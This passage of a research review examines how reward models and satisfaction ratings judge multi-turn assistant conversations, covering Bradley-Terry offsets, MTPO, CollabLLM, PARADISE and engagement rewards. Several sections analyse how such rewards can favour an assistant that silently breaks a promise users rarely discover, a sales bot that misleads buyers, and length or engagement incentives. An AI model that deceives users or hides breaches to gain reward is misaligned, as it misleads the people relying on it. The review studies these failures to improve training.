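The loss doesn't determine the offset for each prompt, but every trained network produces one, and because the network shares weights across prompts, its offsets may be more sensible than an arbitrary +3 or −3. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how useful these offsets are for selecting training data in *Poolwise*. Developers often score replies to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones overall. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt doesn't change which of its replies is best, but it can change how many of them are selected.

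The protocol starts with a pool of scored replies and quality labels from outside the reward model. It selects a fixed share of the pool with the highest scores, usually 30 per cent, and reports the average label of the selected replies. It separately reports how well the model ranks replies within each prompt.

To test whether training can improve the offset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of replies from 0 to 4. They trained models on groups of four replies to each of 5,239 prompts. The error for one group is

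average of (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − t)²,

where e_j is the score of reply j minus its rating, ē is the average of these errors, r̄ is the average score and t is a target. The left-hand term penalizes wrong differences between the replies, while (r̄ − t)² penalizes a wrong overall level. If two replies have ratings of 4 and 2 but scores of 1 and −1, the difference is right and the first term is zero. With their true average rating of 3 as the target, the second term is 9.

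One training version used each prompt's correct average rating as the target. Another shuffled the averages among the prompts, and a third omitted the term, which leaves the offset as unconstrained as it is in Bradley-Terry training. Everything else was the same, and each version was run with five random seeds. The table shows the results on 1,123 new prompts for models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

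| Average ratings in training | Pairs ranked correctly, 1.7B | Rating of selected replies, 1.7B | Pairs ranked correctly, 0.6B | Rating of selected replies, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| Omitted | 76.1% | 3.226 | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the model without the averages ranked replies to the same prompt best but selected a worse set than the model with the correct averages. Random selection would give a rating of 2.850, and selection by the human ratings would give 3.808. The larger model achieved about 52 per cent of the possible improvement over random selection with the correct averages and 39 per cent without them. A developer who chose between these models by within-prompt accuracy, the usual benchmark, would pick the one that selects a worse set.

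Another experiment included Bradley-Terry training itself. The models learned from 6,667 preference pairs in the related HelpSteer2 dataset and then selected replies from HelpSteer. At the larger size, the replies the Bradley-Terry model selected were rated 3.042 on average, compared with 3.222 for a model trained on ratings with the correct averages. Their within-prompt accuracies were much closer, at 66.8 and 68.1 per cent.

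Yet the offsets of existing reward models contain useful information. For six released models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the model's average score for 12 other replies to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected replies by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained only on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their offsets were informative even though their loss function did not require it. This is probably because a network that learns to reward clear explanations for one prompt will also reward them for others.

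The offsets also reflect things that people do not value. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for between 34 and 64 per cent of the variation in the six models' scores, but about zero per cent of the variation in human ratings. All 17 models tested gave lower average scores to replies to the longer half of single-turn prompts, although human ratings showed no clear difference. If the same happens as a conversation grows, an assistant trained on total scores could have an incentive to keep its transcripts short.

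### Putting a reply under the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also kept replies fixed and replaced the prompts. Pairing a reply with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. For 88 to 99 per cent of replies, the original prompt gave a higher score than any of four wrong ones, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The drop was smaller, 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations, when the substitute was a sub-question of the original prompt.

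Each of these penalties compares scores across two prompts, so an offset could in principle produce or hide it. Still, even models trained only on comparisons within prompts learned to penalize a mismatch. In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiments with HelpSteer2, the average penalty was about 2.0 standard deviations after Bradley-Terry training and 2.8 after training on ratings.

Scores for replies to the same original prompt still clustered together after every prompt was replaced with one fixed instruction. Replies to one prompt tend to share a topic, length and style, and these features evidently affect the model's scores. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the offset therefore depended on the model processing the original prompt and the reply together.

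When the researchers removed everything before the user's last message in 163 longer conversations, the score of the final reply moved by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations on average. This shows that the history affects scores, but the whole shift could be an offset shared by all replies to the same transcript, which would leave their ranking unchanged. Showing an effect on the ranking would require something like the swapped-turn test.

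These experiments concern data selection, and better selection did not demonstrably produce better assistants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model on data selected with either the original or the adjusted scores, and evaluations by two judge models showed no difference between the results.

Ratings also might not solve the promise problem. Suppose raters give a 4 to a reply that keeps the budget promise and a 4 to a silent edit when there was no promise. These ratings fix the offset, but only because each reply was right in its circumstances. They provide little evidence about whether the user was better off with the promise, unless the raters were instructed to judge that.

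### Comparing replies to different prompts

A more direct remedy is to let raters compare replies to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the mathematics does not require a shared prompt. They argue that comparing across prompts should make the labels more accurate. People make more mistakes when two replies are nearly equal in quality, as two replies from the same model to the same prompt often are. Replies to different prompts differ more on average, so the better one should be easier to identify.

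They prove this assuming, among other things, that reply quality for each prompt has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. In one example with a normal distribution, raters label 67.5 per cent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average reply quality also varied between prompts, with three times the variance within a prompt, their formula would give about 78 per cent for pairs from different prompts.

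Sun and colleagues then tested the idea with replies from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They trained each reward model on 40,000 comparisons and used it to select the best of 500 replies to each test prompt. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better replies than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when they deliberately paired replies of similar quality, and it shrank when they paired the best and worst of ten replies. Random pairs were about as close in quality as the deliberately similar ones.

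The experiment used existing reward models in place of human raters and added artificial errors, which were more common when the scores were closer. This assumes that a rater can score replies to different prompts on a common scale, and that a large difference in quality is as easy to judge between replies to different prompts as between replies to the same prompt. The reward models' scores also included offsets that varied by prompt. If the models were trained only on same-prompt comparisons, human preferences had not determined these offsets, which partly influenced the models' cross-prompt choices. The evaluation did not test those choices, because it always selected among replies to one prompt.

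Human ratings give mixed evidence on whether people agree about which prompts received better replies. In HelpSteer, where a different annotator could rate each reply, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a correlation of 0.38 between the average ratings of two halves of a prompt's replies, so people agreed to some extent. In HelpSteer2, where raters judged the replies to a prompt in sequence, the corresponding correlation was about −0.1. Seeing the replies together may have led raters to use the scale to contrast them, but the two datasets also had different raters and different sources of replies. Raters in both datasets were never asked to choose between replies to different prompts, so how reliably people can do this remains uncertain.

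The clip experiments give some reason for optimism, since agents learned most of the robot and game tasks from people's comparisons of clips with different starting points. However, both clips in each comparison came from the same task, so the contractors could judge them by one standard. A recipe and a legal summary share no such standard. The promise example is closer to the clips, because both branches begin with the same user asking for the same report.

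Even so, to judge whether the promise was worth making, a rater has to see both conversations from the point where they diverge. The last reply of each branch would not be enough, since part of the promise's value depends on what happened between the two turns. The user may have stopped checking the figures during that time because they expected a warning.

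## Comparing whole conversations: the Education Dialogue experiment

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on preferences between whole conversations. The two conversations in each comparison have the same opening, such as the topic of a lesson, but can differ from the first reply onwards. A judge reads both to the end and picks the better one.

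They wait until the end because the quality of a turn often depends on later turns. For example, a chatbot that doesn't know enough to answer a question well can answer anyway or ask the user for details. A rater comparing these two replies can't tell whether asking was worthwhile without seeing what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. Similarly, a rater who sees the chatbot make a promise can't yet tell whether it will keep it.

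### A rival that starts from the beginning

Shani and colleagues drop the Bradley-Terry assumption. Their preference model takes two finished conversations and directly returns the probability that the judge prefers the first, so it can represent cyclic preferences. Suppose the judge prefers a lecture to a quiz, a quiz to a discussion and a discussion to a lecture, each 70 per cent of the time. No style is best, but a teacher who uses each style a third of the time does as well as any rival. Against a teacher who always lectures, for example, the mixed-style teacher wins (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7) / 3 = 50 per cent of comparisons.

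The aim of training is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference. No policy can guarantee a win rate above half, because it would win only half the time against an exact copy of itself.

The algorithm also needs a value for each reply. In reinforcement learning, this usually comes from a Q-function, which gives the expected result of taking an action in a given state and following the policy from then on. In Shani and colleagues' version, Q(x, y) is the probability that the judge will prefer the finished conversation to one by a rival policy if the assistant sends reply y after transcript x. They subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. The rival starts from the opening, so its conversation may never pass through x.

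In the budget example, this allows a breach to count against the turn that made the promise. Suppose the judge prefers a kept promise to no promise 70 per cent of the time, and prefers either of these to a broken promise 90 per cent of the time. The assistant makes the promise in half of its conversations, and its rival is a copy of itself. Ignoring the penalty, the chances of beating the rival are:

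| | Assistant keeps 50% of promises | Assistant keeps 90% of promises |
|---|---|---|
| After keeping the promise | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| After breaking the promise | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| On making the promise | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| On making no promise | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Making a promise is worse than not making one for an assistant that keeps half of its promises, but better for one that keeps 90 per cent. Comparing only the final replies after a promise would show that keeping it is better than breaking it, but would not determine the prefix offset, which is needed to find the value of promising.

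Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), their main algorithm, repeatedly has the policy compete against itself and updates the probability of each reply:

new π(y | x) is proportional to μ(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1 − αη) · exp(η · Q(x, y)),

where π is the current policy, μ the reference policy, η the step size and α the strength of the pull towards the reference. With α = 0 and η = 1, one update from the first column of the table raises the chance of keeping a promise from 50 to 62 per cent and lowers the chance of making one from 50 to 47.5 per cent.

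Shani and colleagues prove that, when α is positive, MTPO converges to the only equilibrium of the game with the penalty. After t updates, their bound on the remaining distance to that equilibrium is roughly proportional to 1/t. The proof assumes a separate set of probabilities for every transcript. For language models, they estimate the values with a second neural network and leave out a term that limits the size of each update, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

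### A teacher, a student and a written standard

To test the method, the researchers had Google's Gemini Ultra write lessons of roughly 10 to 15 turns on topics from photosynthesis to the French Revolution. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as hands-on activities, and may become anxious, rude or disengaged if taught another way. The teacher also has a preferred method and doesn't know the student's. The researchers trained two smaller models on these conversations, one to play each role, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the teacher.

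Gemini Ultra also served as the judge. Its written criteria are that the teacher explains clearly and enthusiastically and encourages questions, and that the student feels comfortable seeking clarification, offering ideas and respectfully disagreeing. They explicitly cover more than whether the student understood the topic.

The criteria don't include keeping one's word. In a sample lesson, the teacher tells a bored student they will build a scale model of the solar system, and they start building it two turns later. The teacher also says they will review the material after finishing the model, but the lesson ends without a review. Someone judging the whole lesson could count the missing review against the teacher, but only if they notice it and think it matters.

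The main comparison was with two kinds of single-turn training. In the first, the judge decided which of two teacher replies at the same point would lead to a better interaction. In the second, the models continued the lesson from each reply, and the judge compared the finished lessons. Another method, multi-turn RLHF, fitted Bradley-Terry scores to whole conversations.

The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's lessons, based on 1,000 conversations per entry. MTPO-τ, a variant of MTPO, competes against a blend of the current and reference policies. Single-turn RLHF here uses the judge's choices between replies. The paper gives two slightly inconsistent results for one comparison.

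| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ over imitation training alone | 91% | 96% |
| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93% or 95% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |

For the smaller model, switching to whole-conversation judgments while keeping Bradley-Terry scores made only a modest difference. Most of the gain came with MTPO-τ, which also replaced the fixed scores with comparisons against an improving policy. For the larger model, both changes mattered.

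Shani and colleagues suggest that single-turn training did worse partly because the long-term effect of a reply is hard to judge. But in separate tests with a smaller judge model, RLHF based on finished lessons, which show what happened after each reply, did no better than RLHF based on replies alone, winning 48.5 per cent of comparisons. Their other two explanations fit this result better. One is that a reply's value changes as the policy improves. The other is that comparing replies from the same point in a conversation doesn't show how that conversation compares with ones that took a different path.

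The experiment was a proof of concept with small models and a simulated student. No human judged the lessons; Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The win rates show that the method can satisfy a judge over a whole conversation, but they don't measure whether students would learn more or trust the teacher.

### A sale price and a buyer's beliefs

In a second test, Car Dealer, a simulated dealer tried to sell a car for as much as possible, and a program generated preferences between conversations from the sale prices. MTPO reached an average reward of 57.1, close to the 58.4 of an algorithm that received the prices directly. When trained on a fixed set of preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Comparisons of whole conversations can therefore be enough for a model to learn a strategy that takes several turns.

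A dealer could also raise the price by misleading the buyer, and this reward would not discourage it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of deception. In one of its tasks, a simulated seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs about the house before and after the conversation, and the seller's penalty grows with the increase in the buyer's error per message. This measure correlated at 0.79 with 20 people's ratings of 60 dialogues, more strongly than four existing measures of deception.

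A model trained with this penalty had an average deception score of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-trained version. Its task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The penalty can detect a false impression that builds up over several messages, but someone has to supply the true facts about the house. It also wouldn't detect a broken promise that left the buyer with accurate beliefs.

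### Rewarding a reply by its simulated future

Another approach still scores single replies but bases each score on what might happen next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation after each candidate reply. The reward is

the average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation),

where R combines success at the task, a language model's rating of engagement and a penalty for length.

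In one case, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a reply with complete code, although it relied on wrong guesses about what the user wanted. A reply that first asked about the user's preferences scored higher when judged by the simulated future of the conversation. A model trained this way scored 18.5 per cent higher on task measures than the best untrained baselines. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, it raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. It also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it answered 72 per cent of clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent before training.

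The Q-function in MTPO models the effect of each reply, although Wu and colleagues criticise earlier multi-turn methods, including that of Shani and colleagues, for learning from completed conversations instead of modelling this effect. MTPO estimates the effect with a trained network, while CollabLLM uses fresh simulations. To save computation, CollabLLM looks only a few turns ahead, and Wu and colleagues found that two turns were a good compromise. It would therefore reward the budget promise whether or not the assistant kept it forty messages later.

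Both methods also depend on how realistic the simulated people are. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and tested them with 283 people. Training with a language model told to play a user gave no clear benefit: people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51 per cent of the time. With a simulator trained on real users' messages, the figure was 58 per cent. CollabLLM's gains with real people suggest that role-playing simulators can be good enough for some tasks.

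Simulated users may be less suitable for teaching trustworthiness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in customer-service conversations. The simulated customers were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and rated the interactions more favourably than people did. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly instead of objecting. If a simulated user reacts to a broken promise this way, the judge sees little in the rest of the conversation that would justify penalising the breach.

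### One label for many turns

Even an accurate judgment of a whole conversation does not identify which turns made it good or bad. This is the credit assignment problem. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes how training on the outcome alone gives the same credit to useful questions, errors and later repairs. If an assistant breaks its promise but apologises so well that the judge prefers its conversation, such training reinforces both the broken promise and the apology.

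Comparing the conversation with others doesn't isolate the breach either, because the conversations may be in quite different situations by that turn, a problem *RTPO* (2026) analyses. One could instead try several replies at every turn and continue each to the end, but the number of branches grows exponentially, as *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, points out. Four replies at each of ten turns would produce more than a million conversations. MTPO avoids this branching by training its value network on many conversations, though the network's estimates may be wrong.

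Other researchers divide a single rating among the turns. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) learns turn scores from a person's rating of the session, guided by signals such as the listener's facial expressions. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) instead prompts a language model to distribute the rating over one speaker's utterances so that the parts add up to the total. Its data are video conversations that average 159 turns, with one rating of how positive or negative a participant felt.

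People preferred the resulting dialogue agents to those from earlier methods, but the same total rating can be divided in many ways. If a user rates the budget conversation −2, the whole amount could go to the silent edit, or half of it could go to the promise, and the language model rather than the user chooses between these divisions.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of individual turns experimentally. They studied conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task bit by bit. Their "Turn Surgery" replaces one earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", replays the user's recorded messages and has the model regenerate all its later replies. They applied it to 237 conversations that had gone worse than when the model received the full task at once. In 64 per cent of these, at least one replacement improved the final result. Averaged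 across conversations, 58 per cent of replacements left the final result unchanged and 11 per cent made it worse. How close a turn was to the end made little difference.

Some of the improvements may be due to chance, because the researchers chose conversations with poor results and each had about six opportunities to improve. When they reran 60 of the cases with the largest effects twice, only 72 per cent came out the same way (better, unchanged or worse) all three times.

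Turn Surgery could show whether a later warning depends on the budget promise, but it would miss much of the promise's effect on the user because it keeps the user's messages fixed. A user who had never received the promise might have checked the figures and asked about them. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes tests with fixed transcripts from interactive ones, in which a reply affects what the user says next.

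### Training on longer conversations

Longer training examples can help even if raters still judge only the last reply. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies at the end of a conversation with their replies to the same request on its own. The in-conversation reply won 40 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 48 per cent for GPT-5.2. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to the preference data for the open model Olmo 3 7B raised its in-conversation win rate from 35 to 41 per cent.

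However, the final request in these conversations makes sense without the earlier turns, and the method generates each user message independently of the others. The examples therefore help a model handle longer transcripts but don't teach it that an earlier commitment can change which reply is right.

Training on more turns does not always help. In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. After each wrong answer, they prompted it to reflect and try again. They tested three reward schemes: rewarding every reply, rewarding only the last reply, and rewarding every reply but giving less when the model took more turns. None had a clear advantage over single-turn training when the model could make up to eight attempts in one conversation. All three lowered its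 accuracy on independent attempts, the third by the least.

These problems contain all the necessary information from the start, and Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to such tasks. A promise adds a new requirement partway through the conversation, so their result is weak evidence against training on whole conversations to teach promise-keeping. The result still gives developers a reason to use such training selectively.

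### Long transcripts and separate openings

Human judgments of whole conversations would also be slow to collect. The video conversations above average more than 4,200 words, so a rater would have to read about 8,500 words to give one preference. A tired rater may judge mainly by the ending and forget a promise made near the beginning. Asking raters to list the assistant's commitments as they read could help, but would take even longer.

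These judgments also do not reveal faults in a policy's overall behavior, such as breaking promises too often. When MTPO's policy competes against itself, the judge sees two conversations by the same policy, but two are too few to show how often it does something.

Finally, the method compares only conversations with the same opening, so it doesn't establish whether a good conversation with one opening is better than a good conversation with another. This doesn't matter for training within one session, because the assistant doesn't control how the user begins. But suppose the assistant promises on Monday to warn the user before changing the budget, then changes a figure without warning when the user returns on Thursday. If the judge sees Thursday's session as a separate conversation, the judge can't count the change as a broken promise. Both sessions would have to be in one record, and the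 assistant would need access to the promise on Thursday to have a chance of keeping it.

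## PARADISE: rating a spoken dialogue as a whole

People can also judge a finished conversation without comparing it with another. Researchers who built telephone dialogue systems in the 1990s often asked callers how satisfied they were. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) used these ratings to work out what makes a call good.

Walker and colleagues compare two example agents that give train times. Agent A asks the caller to confirm every detail, while Agent B goes straight to the next question and relies on the caller to object if it has misheard. An earlier study had found that confirming every detail completed more transactions but took about twice as long, and it offered no way to determine whether completion or speed mattered more. Walker and colleagues used callers' satisfaction to weigh one against the other.

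### Predicting satisfaction from the record of a call

Each caller gets a task, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and fills in a questionnaire afterwards. The scheme predicts satisfaction with

performance = α·N(κ) − [w_1·N(c_1) + … + w_n·N(c_n)].

Here κ (kappa) measures task success. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs (utterances that correct a misunderstanding). The weights α and w_1 to w_n set how much each factor matters. N puts the factors on a common scale by subtracting each factor's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

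To calculate κ, researchers compare the details exchanged in the calls with an answer key:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the share of details that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. If 79.5 per cent match and chance would give 7.9 per cent, κ is 0.716 / 0.921 = 0.78. A κ of 1 means that every detail was right.

Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the questionnaire scores. Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for 16 callers. Only task success and repairs had significant weights, and the fitted formula was 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs). The average κ was 0.75 (standard deviation 0.35), and the average number of repairs was 18.5 (standard deviation 12.3). The table applies the formula to three of the calls.

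| Call | κ | Repairs | N(κ) | N(repairs) | Performance | Caller's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B, successful | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | −1.47 | 1.43 | 6 |
| Agent A, successful | 1 | 10 | 0.73 | −0.69 | 0.83 | 4 |
| Agent A, unsuccessful | 0.19 | 30 | −1.60 | 0.93 | −1.37 | 1 |

For the second call, performance is 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69 = 0.83. The first call counts as having half a repair because the caller's correction also supplied a new detail. Over all their calls, Agent B averaged 0.44 and Agent A averaged −0.44. Agent A had the higher average κ, but Agent B's callers had far fewer misunderstandings to correct.

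The formula explained 92 per cent of the variance in these invented ratings, but it predicts real callers' ratings less well. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a follow-up with 544 real dialogues on three telephone systems: ELVIS for email, TOOT for train times and ANNIE for dialling and messages. A formula fitted to 90 per cent of the dialogues explained about half of the variance in the rest. One fitted to ELVIS alone explained 55 per cent for TOOT and 36 per cent for ANNIE. A formula fitted to novices explained only 4 per cent for experienced users of ANNIE, so the weights evidently depend on the caller as well as the system.

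Ratings of finished calls have an advantage over choices between replies to one transcript, because they put calls that took different paths on a single scale. If a system made promises at random, the difference in average satisfaction between calls with and without a promise would help determine the prefix offset, but it would measure only the promise's effect on callers' satisfaction.

### Rating each exchange in light of the call so far

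A rating at the end of a call doesn't show where the call went wrong. Alexander Schmitt and Stefan Ultes therefore developed Interaction Quality, a score from 1 to 5 for every exchange. Every call starts at 5, and expert annotators listen to a recording and rate each exchange based only on the call up to that point.

Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2016), in *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation*, used ratings of 4,885 exchanges from 200 calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. Three advanced students rated each exchange, and the median became its score. The students agreed moderately (κ = 0.54). In a laboratory study described in the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, expert ratings correlated with users' own ratings at 0.66.

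Ultes and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the scores. They measured its accuracy separately for each of the five scores and took the average, so guessing would give 0.20. The classifier reached 0.328 using only information about the current exchange, and 0.454 using only totals and averages over the whole call. Combining both with information about the last three exchanges gave 0.495, and extending that window to nine exchanges raised accuracy to 0.549. Removing the information about the current exchange from the combined set made almost no difference.

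Some of this accuracy was probably an artefact of the test method. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, pointed out that the usual test allowed parts of the same call to appear in both the training and the test data. When he tested an earlier classifier on entirely new calls, its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The overlap may have favoured the history features in particular, since running totals change little from one exchange to the next. But a neural network given every exchange so far reached 0.54 on new calls.

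These classifiers used a narrow history, mainly how confidently the system had recognised the caller's speech, how often it had failed and how often it had repeated a question. An annotator could lower the score for a broken promise, but a classifier with these inputs could not predict the lower score.

Judging each exchange in light of the history also proved difficult when conversations covered many subjects. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), a small study of Amazon's assistant Alexa, annotators' Interaction Quality ratings correlated at only 0.26 with one another and 0.36 with users' ratings. When annotators rated each response without tracking the dialogue so far, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.76. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) adopted these simpler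 ratings for single turns, partly because they were easier to collect, and asked users to rate the dialogue as a whole. Raters may agree more about single responses because they don't have to take the earlier conversation into account, which is the hardest part to judge.

### Training a dialogue system on satisfaction

Predicted satisfaction can also serve as a reward. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, had 73 people make 219 calls to ELVIS while it chose at random among several strategies, such as asking callers for one detail at a time or letting them take the lead. A PARADISE formula fitted to these calls explained 39 per cent of the variance in satisfaction. Walker used the formula's prediction as the only reward, given at the end of each call, so the strategies in a call shared credit for the overall result.

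The learned policy asked for one detail at a time. In a small test with six new real callers, it received an average satisfaction score of 31.7, compared with 27.5 for the random version, although its calls were longer.

Walker measured task success by whether callers believed they had completed the task, instead of checking it against an answer key, because earlier results suggested that callers' belief predicted satisfaction better. This is sensible if the aim is to predict satisfaction, but it means that a caller who has the wrong phone number and doesn't know it counts as a success.

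*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of this gap. A user had to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user never asked for the address, and the system gave only the phone number, but the user still rated the call a success. Su and colleagues found that users often forgot part of their task.

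Their restaurant system earned 20 points for a successful call and lost one point per turn. A reward model learned to predict whether the user would report success, and the system asked the user only when the prediction was uncertain. The model also allowed for random errors in users' answers. Over 850 training calls, it needed only about 150 answers. In the last 350 calls, users reported success 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 87.1 per cent for a system that asked after every call and treated every answer as correct.

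The result shows that a learned reward can work better than raw feedback, at least by the users' own reports. It doesn't show which system completed more tasks. Allowing for random errors helps only when users sometimes judge correctly. If nearly all of them overlook the same fault, the reward model will learn not to penalize it.

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-Independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, replaced reported success with estimated Interaction Quality. In the version that Ultes later tested, the reward for a call is

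5·(q − 1) − T,

where q is the estimated quality at the last turn and T is the number of turns. A six-turn call with a final quality of 4 earns 15 − 6 = 9 points.

Ultes trained the quality estimator only on the Pittsburgh bus calls, then used it to train systems that helped simulated users find restaurants, hotels and laptops. Without simulated recognition errors, these systems completed 98 per cent of tasks, the same as systems rewarded for task success, but their average estimated quality was higher, at 3.48 compared with 3.31. With a 30 per cent error rate, estimated quality was 2.97 compared with 2.78, and task success was nearly equal. The same estimator supplied the rewards and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may reflect its errors. According to Ultes, the 2017 study had already validated the general approach with real users.

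### The course of a conversation with a language model

Researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline, according to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), but researchers working on language models have returned to predicting satisfaction from how a conversation unfolds. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, collected about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant, each with a satisfaction rating from the user. They converted each turn into a vector representing its meaning, so a conversation traces a path through the vector space. Their method, TRACE, predicts satisfaction from properties of the path and the timing, such as how far the conversation drifts from the user's goal, how sharply it jumps between turns and how long the pauses are.

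They tested TRACE on 5,423 pairs of conversations with different ratings, always predicting for users left out of the training data. TRACE picked the higher-rated conversation 68 per cent of the time, and a language model that read the full transcript did so 70 per cent of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80 per cent, so each captured information the other didn't.

Satisfaction depended on the order of events. It was lowest when a relevant first response was followed by an erratic conversation, which Gooding and Grefenstette call the "Broken Promise" effect, and highest when a poor start was followed by a stable conversation. The name refers to disappointed expectations, and the assistant need not have promised anything. The path also would not reveal much about whether a real promise was kept, since a silent edit and an honest statement that no figures needed changing could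 both keep the conversation smoothly on topic.

Gooding and Grefenstette did not train an assistant on this signal. If the effect of a poor start is causal, training on it could reward an assistant for starting badly and then recovering.

Differences between users remain a problem, as they were for PARADISE. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,474 assistant turns that 90 users rated while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. For each user, a language model summarised past ratings from other kinds of task, including what separated an acceptable response from an unsatisfactory one. Another step adjusted the model's predictions to the user's rating habits, because some people give high scores more readily than others.

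The resulting predictions correlated at 0.36 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for language models without this personal information. Simply reusing a score from the user's most similar past case gave 0.33, so much of the gain may come from knowing how a person tends to rate. This method's record of what a user has liked is different from a record of what the assistant owes them.

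### A breach the user never discovers

A satisfaction rating can depend on a whole conversation, including a promise made at the start, but only on the parts the user knows about. Until the user in the budget example discovers the silent edit, the conversation looks to them like one in which no figure needed correcting.

The reward formula that Ultes used can even favour the breach. Suppose the user would give a final quality of 4 either way, and the silent edit takes ten turns while the flagged change takes eleven. The silent edit earns 15 − 10 = 5 points and the flagged change earns 15 − 11 = 4. Now suppose that a user who discovers the edit before rating the conversation gives it a 2, which makes its reward −5. If the chance of discovery is p, the silent edit earns on average

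(1 − p)·5 + p·(−5) = 5 − 10p.

This is less than 4 only if p is above 10 per cent. Below that, training on satisfaction teaches the assistant to break the promise. A user who discovers the edit a week later has already given the rating, so that discovery doesn't count towards p.

Adding kept promises to the PARADISE formula as another predictor would not solve this. The regression would give them weight only as far as they changed callers' ratings, and every undiscovered breach would pull that weight towards zero. Interaction Quality has a similar limit even though experts assign it, because they are told to take the caller's point of view. To penalise the silent edit, an annotator would need the file's change log and an instruction to judge whether the assistant kept its promise, whatever the user believed.

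## Chai and GPT-4o: engagement and user approval as rewards

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for Chai, an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained the models on whether users wrote another message or stopped, which can be observed for every user, whereas few users fill in a questionnaire. The company behind Chai wanted its users to talk for longer and come back more often.

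### Predicting whether the user will reply

The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned on novels. The team could label replies without paying raters because the app logged what users did after each one. One label was 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and 0 otherwise. In a conversation with ten replies and K = 2, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Another label was 0 if the user requested a new version of the reply, and 1 otherwise. The team also tried star ratings, which the app asked for on 5 per cent of replies.

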